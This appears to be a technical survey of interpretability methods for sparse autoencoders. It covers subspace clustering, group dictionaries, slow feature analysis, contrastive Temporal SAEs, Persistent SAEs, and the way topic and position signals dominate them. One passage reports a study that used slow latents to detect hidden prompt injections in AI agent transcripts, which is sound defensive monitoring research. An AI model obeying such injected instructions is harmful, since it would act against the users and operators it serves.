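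The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to place many latents in the same plane. Two orthogonal directions can reconstruct a point at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius $t$, but the absolute values of their coefficients sum to $t(|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|)$, which reaches $1.41\,t$ at 45 degrees. A single latent pointing directly at the point can reconstruct it with a coefficient of only $t$. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved that adding such an in-between direction always lowers the penalised loss for a feature spread evenly over a circle or sphere, if the penalty is small enough. The proof covers penalties on the sum of activations, so it does not apply to SAEs with a fixed number of active latents. They also showed that if only $k$ latents may be active on a feature with $d > k$ dimensions, the number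 of latents needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as $(t/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$. For a circle and one active latent, halving the error doubles the number.

In a crowded subspace, neighbouring latents have similar directions. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours. Engels and colleagues used this to find candidate subspaces:

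1. They linked latents with similar decoder directions. In Mistral 7B, whose SAEs had 65,536 latents, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took each connected piece as a cluster. For the roughly 25,000 latents of GPT-2 they used spectral clustering, a standard way to cut a similarity graph into a chosen number of parts.
2. For each cluster, they ran the SAE on many tokens and set all latents outside the cluster to zero. They kept the reconstructions from tokens on which at least one latent of the cluster was active.
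3. They projected these reconstructions onto pairs of principal components and computed the separability and mixture indices.

Links can form chains, so latents for opposite sides of the weekday circle end up in one cluster even though their cosine similarity is close to $-1$.

In Mistral 7B the method produced about 2,700 clusters. The researchers looked through about 2,000 of them and found the circles for days and months, but no other clearly irreducible feature. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or the clustering missed them. The ranking of clusters in GPT-2 was also somewhat sensitive to how the two indices were combined. With a different method, the months circle dropped from 28th place to 105th.

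The weekday plane performed well in a causal test. Engels and colleagues took the plane that clustering found at layer 8 of Mistral 7B, changed the weekday within it, and measured how much the model still preferred the original answer to the new one. The average difference in score was $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for a plane fitted using the weekday labels. When they applied both planes at layer 6, the difference was $-2.32$ for the clustered plane and 0.03 for the fitted one.

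This method uses data, but its irreducibility tests include only tokens on which the cluster is active. This restriction removes the shared switch that gives unrelated pairs a positive energy correlation.

The corpus's influence is harder to remove from the decoder directions, because the SAE learned them from text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that the training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not the recovery of a particular structure. Co-occurrence can shape the geometry. Suppose, for example, that French and legal language have orthogonal unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ and often occur together, each with strength $a$. Two latents represent the pair with a total activation of $2a$. A third latent along $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ represents it alone with an activation of $1.41\,a$, so training favours adding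 this latent if the combination is common enough. Its cosine similarity with each of the original latents is 0.71, above the threshold of 0.5, so the graph can join French to legal language through a latent that exists only because the corpus combines them.

The mixture test might flag this cluster, because its tokens would lie on three lines and at least one line must contain a third or more of them. But the corresponding share for an ideal weekday heptagon is two sevenths, so the margin could be small.

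### Latents that lie in one subspace

The main objection to cosine similarity is that latents spanning the same subspace can be orthogonal. In their work on concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues point out that a few latents that compactly span a subspace may have almost no similarity to one another, and that latents covering adjacent stretches of a curve need not have similar directions either. Cosine similarity failed to recover the groups when they tested it on concepts whose latents they already knew. Four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reconstruct a whole circle with non-negative activations, but neighbouring latents have a cosine similarity of 0, so the threshold would remove every link.

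*k-subspace clustering* avoids this problem. It works like k-means clustering, except that each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace in place of a central point. With $U_g$ for an orthonormal basis of subspace $g$ and $g(j)$ for the cluster of latent $j$, it minimises

$$\sum_j \big\lVert d_j - U_{g(j)}U_{g(j)}^\top d_j\big\rVert^2$$

by assigning each direction to its nearest subspace, refitting each subspace to its members, and repeating. The four latents above all lie in one plane, so they form a cluster with zero error.

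*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applied this method to an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Levinson clustered decoder directions rather than token activations because the directions capture which latents write into similar parts of the residual stream. The goal was to find triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, because a model's beliefs can take these shapes. If a text has three possible hidden states, such as three kinds of speaker, the model's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities that sum to one, and such triples fill a triangle. Levinson sorted the latents into 512 clusters, and separately into 768, fitted these shapes to each cluster's reconstructions, and kept the 13 best candidates.

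A triangle could also appear because each latent covers its own region, with no real mixture of states. Levinson therefore tested whether a token's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent did. The test used two sets of tokens, one near the corners and one in the interior, and five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one set. As a control, Levinson put latents into random groups of the same sizes. Three random groups passed the geometric screening, but none of them passed the prediction test.

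This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the five successes were distributed at random among the 16 clusters, there would be about a 29% chance that all three control groups failed. The test also gives the triangle two free coordinates and each rival latent only one, so a cluster that merges two unrelated features could pass. Levinson raises a similar possibility for the cluster with the strongest result, whose 26 latents may capture several overlapping distinctions. Steering scores did not generally separate the real clusters from the random controls, ranging from 0.12 to 0.42 for the real clusters and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the controls. The highest-scoring cluster, made up of six latents that seem to represent grammatical person, was the only steered cluster that had also passed the prediction test.

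In subspace clustering, a good fit is informative only when a cluster has more latents than its subspace has dimensions, because any two vectors lie in a plane and any $r$ vectors lie in a subspace of $r$ dimensions. The method can therefore find a subspace that an SAE has shattered or diluted, but not a plane that the SAE has captured with two orthogonal latents.

### Dictionaries of groups

Another option is to train a dictionary whose basic unit is a group of directions. Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware SAE has $K$ groups of $r$ directions each. For an activation $x$, it computes $r$ coordinates for every group, $p_k = E_k x$, keeps the $s$ groups with the largest norm $\lVert p_k\rVert$, and adds up their contributions $D_k p_k$. A penalty on the singular values of each product $D_kE_k$ discourages unnecessary dimensions within a group.

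Selection depends only on the norm, so training does not push the directions within a group to be similar. For any rotation $Q$, replacing $E_k$ by $QE_k$ and $D_k$ by $D_kQ^\top$ changes neither the selection nor the reconstruction, so the individual directions are arbitrary and only the subspace matters. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a related dictionary that also forces the directions in each group to be orthogonal. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this dictionary and two variants on artificial data, in which each point was a sum of a few known shapes, such as lines, circles and spheres. Single groups recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for single latents of an ordinary SAE. The paper's results on real networks are for vision models.

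For language models, the closest evidence is Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2. Their dictionary had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. They compared it with ordinary SAEs that had the same total number of directions and the same training data. The tests used ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours:

| Measure | Group dictionary | Best ordinary SAE |
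|---|---|---|
| Family absorption (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Model performance kept when using reconstructions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the main latents for a concept are weak or inactive and other latents represent it instead. To identify the family member, a linear classifier used either one group or up to six latents, chosen for how well they detected the family. Choosing them this way may put ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage, because a latent that is active only on "Tuesday" is a poor detector of weekdays. The absorption score also treats a whole group as one unit, but it rose to 43.4% when the groups had two directions instead of six, so grouping alone is not enough to keep absorption low.

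The groups also affect the model's behaviour. In Mistral 7B, removing the part of an activation that lies in the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the subspaces of control groups left it above 84%.

However, co-occurrence still affects the grouping through the training objective. The budget counts active groups, so two unrelated features that often occur on the same token use two places if they are in separate groups but only one if they share a group. Merging two features frees a place for another group only when they occur together. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that their objective recovers the right subspace for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, but the proof doesn't cover several features at once.

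One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of the group's six-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues had found days, months and years in separate clusters at the same layer. The group makes sense as a collection of time words, but it is probably broader than a single subspace feature.

### Splitting the space into independent parts

Four orthogonal directions that span two planes can be paired in three ways, and all three look the same geometrically. Only the distribution of activations can be used to tell them apart. Statistical independence is a natural criterion, since the definition of a subspace feature already relies on it.

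Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, use this criterion without an SAE. They rotate the activation space with an orthogonal matrix and cut the new coordinates into blocks $h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(S)}$. Training adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour among the others. Close neighbours indicate low entropy $H$, and a rotation does not change the entropy of the whole activation, so the procedure roughly minimises the total dependence between blocks:

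$$\sum_s H\big(h^{(s)}\big) - H(h)$$

The blocks start out small and equal in size. Whenever the mutual information between two blocks stays high relative to their number of dimensions, Huang and Hahn merge them and continue training.

Their reason for expecting such blocks conflicts with the timing proposal. Features that exclude each other, such as different identities of the previous token, can share a few dimensions because the model never has to represent two of them at once. Features that often occur together would interfere if they shared dimensions, so training should make them orthogonal. In a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature active from each of two sets of 20, the two sets ended up in orthogonal subspaces. On this account, frequent co-activation suggests that two features belong to different subspaces. Whether that applies to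 a pair of SAE latents depends on what they represent. Latents for Monday and Tuesday represent alternative values of one variable, whereas the two coordinates of the weekday circle are active together.

To evaluate the blocks in GPT-2, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that earlier researchers had traced through the model, such as the name of a sentence's subject. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt in which only that information differed. They measured how unequally the effect on the output was spread over the blocks, using the Gini coefficient, which is close to 1 when one block accounts for the whole effect. The average was 0.71 for the blocks, 0.56 for subspaces from clustered SAE latents and 0.21 for random subspaces. They had picked their settings using the same five tests, so the 0.71 is biased upward. When the effects were not adjusted for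 the size or variance of the blocks, the clustered latents did better on two of the five tests.

The blocks were also too coarse to isolate a weekday plane, since each had at least 32 dimensions. GPT-2's 768 dimensions have room for only 24 blocks of that size.

Whether two features are independent depends on the corpus, just as their co-activation does. Suppose half the documents are French, half are legal, and in 80% of documents either both labels apply or neither does. The mutual information between the labels is then 0.28 bits. In a corpus with the same proportions of French and legal documents, but where the labels agree only half the time, the mutual information is zero. A merging rule based on mutual information could therefore merge French with legal language in the first corpus and keep them separate in the second.

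Even so, when Huang and Hahn partitioned GPT-2, they found separate blocks at layer 4 for the current token, the previous token, the position in the sequence and the topic. Position and topic both change slowly along a text, so a method that sorts by slowness would group them together.

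## Whether topic, language and format dominate the slowest signals

Topic, language and format (source code, a chat transcript, a multiple-choice exam) often stay the same throughout a document. A signal that carries such information is a *document-level signal*. It is close to the slowest possible, so a method that looks for slow signals should find it first.

### How slow a document-level signal is

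Suppose a researcher places many documents end to end, with an average length of $L$ tokens. A unit-variance signal that is constant within each document and unrelated between documents changes only at the boundaries, where its squared change averages 2, so $\Delta = 2/L$. When $L$ is 1,000, $\Delta$ is 0.002. If the researcher leaves out the steps across boundaries, $\Delta$ is exactly 0.

Now take a signal that drifts within documents, so that its correlation with its own past falls by a factor of $e$ every $\tau_c$ tokens. Then

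$$\Delta = 2 - 2e^{-1/\tau_c} \approx \frac{2}{\tau_c}$$

A correlation time of 20 tokens gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.1, and a signal that is independent from token to token has $\Delta = 2$. To be as slow as the document-level signal, the drifting signal would need a correlation time of about 1,000 tokens, which is the length of a document. $\Delta$ does not depend on how common the document-level property is, because it applies to signals scaled to unit variance. For example, a signal that marks the 1% of documents in Welsh is as slow as one that splits the corpus in half.

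Real signals are mixtures. Let $s$ be the share of a signal's variance that lies between documents (its context part), and let $\rho_w$ be the correlation of the remainder with its value one token earlier. Leaving out boundaries,

$$\Delta = 2(1-s)(1-\rho_w)$$

A signal that follows a changing scene within a document can be as slow as a noisy document label, so slowness alone is not enough to distinguish them. For example, $\Delta = 0.1$ both for a signal with no document part and $\rho_w = 0.95$, and for a document label with 5% random noise, which has $s = 0.95$ and $\rho_w = 0$.

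Real activations fit this picture fairly well. *Language Through a Prism* (Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman, 2020) studied activations in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. It treated each entry of the activations as a signal along the text, split that signal into waves with different periods, and trained classifiers on one band of periods at a time. A wave with a period of $P$ tokens has $\Delta = 2 - 2\cos(2\pi/P)$, so long periods mean slow signals. Periods above 256 tokens, with $\Delta$ below 0.001, gave the best accuracy on the topic of newsgroup posts, much higher than the unfiltered activations did. Periods of 8 to 32 tokens were best for recognising speech acts such as apologies, and periods of 1 to 2 tokens were best for parts of speech. For an input of 512 tokens, the slowest band contains only two waves, one of which is the average over the whole input,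 so the band is almost a document mean.

*Spectral Probing* (2022) learned which frequencies were useful for each task. Topic and sentiment had almost the same profile, concentrated at low frequencies, so grouping by timescale would not separate them.

### The slowest directions separate documents

A researcher usually doesn't have one signal in mind and searches over all directions $w$ for the slowest projection $w \cdot x_t$. For centred activations this means minimising

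$$\frac{w^\top A\, w}{w^\top B\, w}, \qquad A = \big\langle (x_t - x_{t-1})(x_t - x_{t-1})^\top \big\rangle, \quad B = \big\langle x_t x_t^\top \big\rangle$$

The solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue problem $Aw = \lambda Bw$, where $\lambda$ is the $\Delta$ of the resulting signal. The direction with the smallest $\lambda$ gives the slowest signal.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for labelled data, solves a similar problem. It looks for the direction that maximises

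$$f = \frac{w^\top S_B\, w}{w^\top S_W\, w}$$

where the between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far apart the class means are, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far points lie from the mean of their own class.

The two methods are connected, as Klampfl and Maass showed in *Replacing supervised classification learning by Slow Feature Analysis in spiking neural networks*. They made a time series by drawing random points from one class and occasionally switching to another. If the classes are documents and the points are tokens, the switching parameter $a$ is about $1/L$. With $N$ points in total,

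$$B = \tfrac{1}{N}(S_W + S_B), \qquad A = \tfrac{2}{N}(S_W + a\,S_B)$$

Substituting these into the eigenvalue problem gives

$$\lambda = \frac{2(1 + af)}{1 + f}$$

For any $a < 1$, $\lambda$ falls as $f$ rises. The slowest direction is therefore the one that best separates the documents, the second slowest separates them second best, and so on, all without document labels. In simulations with two classes, Klampfl and Maass found that the slowest direction stayed reasonably close to Fisher's direction until the probability of switching classes approached 0.5, where the order of the points no longer carries information about their class.

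The derivation assumes that tokens within a document are independent draws, which is false for text. Klampfl and Maass also analysed classes made up of smooth trajectories, where the slowest direction is a compromise between separating the classes and varying smoothly within each trajectory. Smoother trajectories shift the compromise towards smooth variation. By the formula for mixtures, a drifting signal with no document part is slower than a noisy document label whenever $\rho_w > s$. For example, a signal with a correlation time of 20 tokens is slower than a label with 10% noise, which has $\Delta = 0.2$. Document-level signals should therefore dominate when some direction isolates them cleanly, but whether such a direction exists has to be tested empirically.

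### Contrastive losses reward recognising the document

Temporal SAEs use a contrastive loss instead of minimising $\Delta$, but they can satisfy it just by recognising the document. In a batch of 1,024 pairs from different documents, picking out a token's neighbour takes at most 10 bits of information.

The high-level latents are non-negative, so the cosine similarity of two lists lies between 0 and 1. Each half of the loss is smallest when the two tokens of a pair have identical lists and tokens from different texts share no active latents. Latents that only label the document meet both conditions. With 1,024 pairs, they reduce each half of the loss to 5.93, the minimum, compared with 6.93 for latents that never change. In practice, the high-level latents must also reconstruct the activation, so they cannot be pure labels.

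Speech researchers met the same problem earlier. In a recording, the speaker stays constant as topic does in a document, while the speech sounds change quickly. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network to pick out the true continuation of a recording from a set of negatives. They then tested how well a linear classifier could identify speech sounds from the network's output:

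| Source of the negatives | Accuracy on speech sounds |
|---|---|
| Other recordings, mixed speakers | 57.3% |
| Other recordings, same speaker | 64.6% |
| The same recording | 65.2% |

The first row corresponds to the Temporal SAE. When the network could reject the negatives by the speaker's voice alone, it learned less about speech sounds, though still far more than an untrained network, which scored 27.6%. Chung, Hsu and colleagues gave this explanation for a similar result of their own in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019). Drawing negatives from the same recording lowered the error on speech sounds from 51.3% to 47.5% when the network predicted two steps ahead, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at longer range. In *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021), the same change improved the detection of boundaries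 between sounds and between words on both datasets, though the gain for sounds was tiny on one of them.

Work on images suggests this is a general property of contrastive training. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) found that the choice of pairs affects which features a network learns, and that improving one feature often harms another. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) concluded that the loss mainly teaches easily detected features that are enough to match the pairs.

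An ablation by Bhalla and colleagues shows the same kind of trade-off in Temporal SAEs. They replaced the adjacent token in each pair with a random one from the preceding 25 or so tokens, then repeated their probes on Pythia-160M with five latents. Accuracy changed by +0.11 on context, −0.10 on syntax and −0.02 on semantics. The context label is the question a token came from, so it identifies the sequence. If pairing more distant tokens had brought out more meaning in general, accuracy on semantics, which is labeled by the question's subject, should also have risen. It fell slightly, so the gain was specific to telling one text from another.

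This evidence is limited because the ablation table gives no error bars. Tokens from one question also share particular facts and names, so "context" is more than an arbitrary label. Bhalla and colleagues did not include the obvious test in their ablations, which is to take negatives from elsewhere in the same document, as the speech researchers did.

### Independent latents that share a topic

Document-level signals also affect statistics that ignore token order. Suppose 10% of a corpus is about one topic. Two latents are each active on half the tokens of those documents, independently of each other, and never active elsewhere. Then $p_i = p_j = 0.05$ and $p_{ij} = 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$, so

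$$\phi = \frac{0.025 - 0.0025}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.47$$

Within any document on the topic, $\phi$ is 0, and in other documents neither latent is ever active. The whole covariance is therefore in the context part. More generally, if the topic takes up a share $\pi$ of the corpus and each latent is active on a fraction $r$ of its tokens,

$$\phi = \frac{r(1-\pi)}{1-\pi r}$$

The order-based statistics give the same number. Each latent's correlation with its own value one token earlier is 0.47, because its activation on the previous token is as informative about the topic as the other latent's activation on the current token. If a latent's projection equals its activation, $R_j(\tau)$ is also 0.47 at every lag within the document. The latent would look persistent, although its activity on each token depends on a separate coin toss.

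A search for groups with slowly changing energy would do worse still. A single latent of this kind has $\Delta \approx 1.05$, which is not very slow. But if a researcher pools $K$ of them, their independent fluctuations partly cancel while the topic signal adds up, and the pooled energy has

$$\Delta = \frac{0.05}{0.0225K + 0.025}$$

For 20 latents this is about 0.1, as slow as a signal with a correlation time of 20 tokens. Each further latent from the topic makes the group slower, so the search would keep adding unrelated latents from the same topic. Completing the weekday plane would not improve the search's score, because the energy of isolated weekday tokens is not slow.

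The formula for $\phi$ also suggests that language and format may cause more trouble than topic. Grammar and markup affect most tokens in a document, while a technical term accounts for only a few. If two latents are each active on 90% of the tokens in a language that makes up 10% of the corpus, $\phi$ is 0.89. If they are each active on 5% of the tokens in a topic of the same size, $\phi$ is 0.05. Researchers sometimes use the ratio $p_{ij}/(p_i p_j)$ instead, which compares co-activation with chance. For latents that share a topic and are otherwise independent, this ratio is $1/\pi$ whatever the value of $r$, so latents that share a topic covering 1% of the corpus co-activate 100 times as often as expected by chance.

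### Evidence from Persistent SAEs

Luo and colleagues measured how much persistence depends on documents. They built a control corpus by splicing together intact sentences from the Pile, a large collection of English text, never placing two sentences from the same document next to each other. For ordinary SAEs, the median of $R_j(\tau)$ fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and as $\tau^{-0.9}$ in the spliced text. On these fits, about a quarter of the persistence at lag 1 remains at lag 64 in natural text, compared with about 2% in spliced text.

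Most long-range persistence therefore depends on continuity beyond the sentence. But splicing also destroys plots, arguments and references to people mentioned earlier, which can change within a document, so the gap between the two curves is better read as an upper limit on what constant properties contribute. The measured gap may be slightly too small, because a model can carry old context across a splice. Bhalla and colleagues saw some latents stay active after the text switched to an unrelated passage.

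Luo and colleagues then built persistence into the SAE. In a *Persistent SAE*, each latent has a state $h_{j,t}$ that mixes its previous state with its current sparse activation $a_{j,t}$:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, and training fits each latent's coefficient $\lambda_j$ along with the other parameters. A latent gets a large $\lambda_j$ only if carrying its state forward improves the reconstruction.

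The slowest latents mostly responded to topics, such as cosmology, cancer registries and muscle cars, but their states fade surprisingly quickly. The largest coefficient among the published examples is 0.92, for cosmology in Gemma-2-2B, and a state with this coefficient fades by a factor of $e$ in about 12 tokens. The largest in Pythia-160M is 0.70, which corresponds to about three tokens. Such a state can stay high through a long document only if the text keeps reactivating the latent.

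To measure topic information, Luo and colleagues joined exam texts from different subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at each token. They varied the share of the dictionary available to the probe. Scores for Gemma-2-2B range from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect):

| Representation and order in which latents were added | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
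| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary SAE, random order | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary SAE with running average ($\lambda = 0.9$), random order | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary SAE with learned $\lambda_j$ and refitted decoder, slowest first | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The best evidence that topic dominates the slowest signals comes from the Persistent SAE. A probe could extract nearly as much subject information from the slowest 1% of its latents (about 164) as from the full dictionary.

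The last two rows use an ordinary SAE. A running average over one reached 0.91, higher than the Persistent SAE, though it reconstructed activations badly. So averaging over neighbouring tokens is enough to reveal the subject. When Luo and colleagues fitted coefficients to an ordinary SAE without retraining its encoder, the slowest latents were hardly better than random ones. Topic information in an ordinary SAE is apparently spread over many latents, and joint training with the timescales concentrates it in a few.

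A comparison on one spliced sequence supports this. The average cosine similarity between states of the slowest latents was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the token-by-token activations of the same latents, the gap was only 0.03. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states are smooth partly by construction, since the update shrinks each change by a factor of $1-\lambda_j$.

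On the same sequence, the Temporal SAE's high-level group had a gap of 0.14. This fits the earlier finding that $R_j(\tau)$ did not clearly separate the Temporal SAE's two groups, whereas latents with larger $\lambda_j$ in the Persistent SAE persisted longer. Many briefly active latents from one document could together satisfy the contrastive loss even if none of them persisted.

Luo and colleagues also grouped latents by co-activation. For each latent, they found the eight *partners* that were most often active within 16 tokens of it, relative to chance. Three example groups corresponded to sports, clinical studies and family. The ratio $1/\pi$ predicts strong co-activation for latents that share only a topic, so strong co-activation within such groups does not indicate a closer relationship.

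Luo and colleagues tested topic more directly in a second experiment. They followed a 256-token segment of exam questions with a new document, on either the same subject or a different one. Partners of the latents that had been active in the first segment were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The difference was smaller for the original latents and absent for randomly chosen latents with similar activity rates and timescales. Both continuations began a new document, so the result cannot come from document identity, and the groups formed by co-activation follow the subject.

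These co-activation partners were not especially useful for predicting each other's contribution to later activations. In a further test on an ordinary SAE, Luo and colleagues let each past latent add a correction along the directions of eight others. Choosing the eight with the most similar decoder directions reduced reconstruction error more than choosing co-activation partners did. The partners were only slightly better than random latents whose directions overlapped just as much with the original latent's direction.

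### Language and format

The Pile is English, so these experiments could not test whether language dominates the slow signals. Work on multilingual models shows at least that suitable latents exist. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) selected latents by how often they are active in each language and found many that were specific to one, mostly in middle and late layers. These latents could be used to identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task, and to influence the language of the model's output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also used SAEs to study how Gemma, Qwen and Llama models commit to an output language.

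Neither work reports how slowly its latents vary. But if latents are active often enough to identify a text's language, much of their variation must be between documents, and all the latents specific to one language share that variation. In a multilingual corpus, a co-variation method should therefore group latents for French articles, French verb endings and French punctuation, even if they have nothing else in common.

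There is less evidence on format, and no study seems to have measured how much of the slow variance comes from it. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that some Temporal SAE latents with different meanings followed the same formatting pattern, rising and falling with the answer options of a multiple-choice question. In the Persistent SAEs, however, the published examples of latents for JavaScript functions, SQL commands, patent citations and software licences all came from the fastest half of the dictionary, and each responded to a short string or phrase. Fast latents like these can still vary together across documents. For example, a latent for "CREATE TABLE" and other SQL latents are active only in documents that contain SQL, which is enough to give them a positive $\phi$.

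Slow latents can also be mistaken for formatting latents. Luo and colleagues found that slower latents were active more often on punctuation and conjunctions, and faster ones on nouns. *FourierSampler* (2026) reported a similar pattern in a diffusion language model, which does not generate text strictly from left to right. In the final layer, slow components dominated the activations at conjunctions and prepositions, while fast components were strongest at nouns. This may be because a comma or an "if" has little content of its own, so its activation mostly reflects context. A researcher who labels a latent by the tokens on which it is active could then mistake a topic latent for a punctuation latent.

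### When dominance by topic is a problem

A good reply is that topic and language are real information that the model needs. A model cannot predict the next word of a French contract without representing that the text is French and a contract. Van den Oord and colleagues argue that slow features, such as the storyline of a book, are often the more interesting ones. On this view, a method that finds topic first has found something important.

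Several experiments support the reply. Tamkin and colleagues continued training BERT with a filter that restricted different parts of the activation to different timescales. Its accuracy on topics rose from 32% to 51%, while its accuracy on parts of speech fell by only 1.5 points. The filtered model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a 100-token gap, where only distant context could help.

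Luo and colleagues tested whether slow latents affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B transcripts of AI agents, some of which had read text with hidden malicious instructions (a *prompt injection*), and asked whether an injection had occurred. A probe trained on slow latents at the end of the suspicious text still detected the injection better than chance hundreds of tokens later, but by then a probe trained on fast latents had fallen towards chance. Shifting the activation along the slow latents' directions also changed the model's answer more, and more consistently, than shifting it along directions from ordinary SAEs.

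Dominance by document-level signals is mostly an advantage for monitoring a conversation or describing a dataset. It is a problem when the aim is to find the coordinates of one concept, because all document-level variables have nearly the same timescale. Subtracting each document's mean would remove these variables, but it would also remove any concept that is constant within documents. Topic may well need several dimensions, and slowness would help to find them, but it would not distinguish them from the dimensions of another document-level variable. For example, sentiment and topic have almost identical frequency profiles, even though two reviews of the same film can reach opposite verdicts.

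## Position in the sequence and causal masking as sources of shared variation

Subtracting each document's mean removes topic, language and format wherever they stay constant, but it leaves every signal that follows token position, and these can change almost as slowly. One source is the position encoding, which represents each token's place in the sequence. Another is the causal mask, which lets a late token attend to hundreds of earlier tokens but an early one to only a few, so their activations differ systematically whatever the text is about. Either source can make unrelated latents vary together.

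### The slowest signal that changes at all

Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, worked out how slow a signal can be if its only obligation is to have mean zero and unit variance. If the ends are free, the slowest signal is half a period of a cosine. On a sequence of $T$ tokens,

$$y_t = \sqrt2\,\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-\tfrac12)}{T}, \qquad \Delta(y) \approx \Big(\frac{\pi}{T}\Big)^2$$

The signal decreases monotonically from near $\sqrt2$ to near $-\sqrt2$. It changes fastest around zero and slowest near the extremes, which gives it unit variance with the smallest possible $\Delta$. The next slowest signals that are uncorrelated with it and with one another are $\sqrt2\cos(j\pi(t-\tfrac12)/T)$ for $j = 2, 3, \dots$, with $\Delta \approx (j\pi/T)^2$.

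For $T = 512$, the minimum $\Delta$ is about 0.00004. A signal that drifts within documents has $\Delta \approx 2/\tau_c$, where $\tau_c$ is its correlation time in tokens, so $\tau_c$ would have to be about 53,000 for the signal to reach that minimum.

A model can come close to the minimum $\Delta$ without storing an exact cosine. If the activation grows linearly with position along some direction, its projection onto that direction has $\Delta \approx 12/T^2$, only 22% above the minimum. Any code from which a linear readout can recover position therefore supplies one of the slowest signals available. Position can account for a tiny share of the activation, as long as some direction isolates it from everything else.

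Within a sequence, only a constant, such as a document-level label, varies more slowly than a half cosine of position. This order can reverse if a researcher places sequences end to end and includes the steps across their boundaries. The half cosine then has to jump back at each boundary, but a full period of a cosine does not, and it has $\Delta \approx (2\pi/T)^2$ for sequences of length $T$. With documents of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.00004, compared with 0.002 for a label that changes from document to document, so position would be the slowest signal.

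Position also produces more than one slow signal. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the slowest and second slowest. Since $y_1^2 = 1 + y_2/\sqrt2$, the second is a shifted and rescaled square of the first, although the two are uncorrelated. A search for slow, uncorrelated directions can therefore return a family of directions that encode only position. Grouping these directions is correct, because a curve that bends through several dimensions as $t$ increases meets the definition of a subspace feature: no rotation makes its coordinates independent. But a latent for something else can also rise or fall along the sequence, and a co-variation method may then add it to the group.

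A half-cosine shape in one text can come from changes in subject rather than a position code. A story that begins at sea and ends in a courtroom could trace this curve along a direction that separates the two subjects, and a story with the subjects in the opposite order would reverse its sign. Position means, which average over many sequences at each position, cancel this kind of drift and keep what depends on position itself.

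### How large the position part is

The best-known measurements of position means are from early 2024. Song and Zhong computed them for sequences of 512 tokens, leaving out the first token because of the unusual amount of attention it receives. Their *relative norm* compares the position means with the full activations, each along its own strongest direction. Its square is a ratio of variances. The following values are for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged over layers:

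| Model | Position encoding | Relative norm of position means | Estimated rank of position means | Similarity of context means, same cluster | Similarity of context means, different clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vector for each position | 0.84 | 11.4 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| BLOOM | Penalty on attention to distant tokens | 0.30 | 10.2 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 | 9.4 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

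In GPT-2, the relative norm was still 0.97 at layer 8, so position accounted for about 95% of the variance along the strongest direction. The relative norm then fell to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.075 at the last layer. Rankings by slowness can therefore differ greatly between the middle and the end of the network.

GPT-2's position means also have the kind of smoothness that a slowness criterion favors. Song and Zhong applied a discrete cosine transform, which breaks a sequence into Wiskott's cosines, to the similarities between position means. The ten lowest frequencies held more than 99% of the energy. Similar curves appeared when they gave BLOOM random tokens, so the curve can't be due only to documents tending to open with titles and introductions.

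The context means were nearly orthogonal to the position means in GPT-2, where the average cosine similarity was 0.05. In Llama 2 it was 0.19, somewhat above the random baseline of about 0.1. Near-orthogonality makes it easier to separate position from topic geometrically, but a single latent's direction can still overlap with both.

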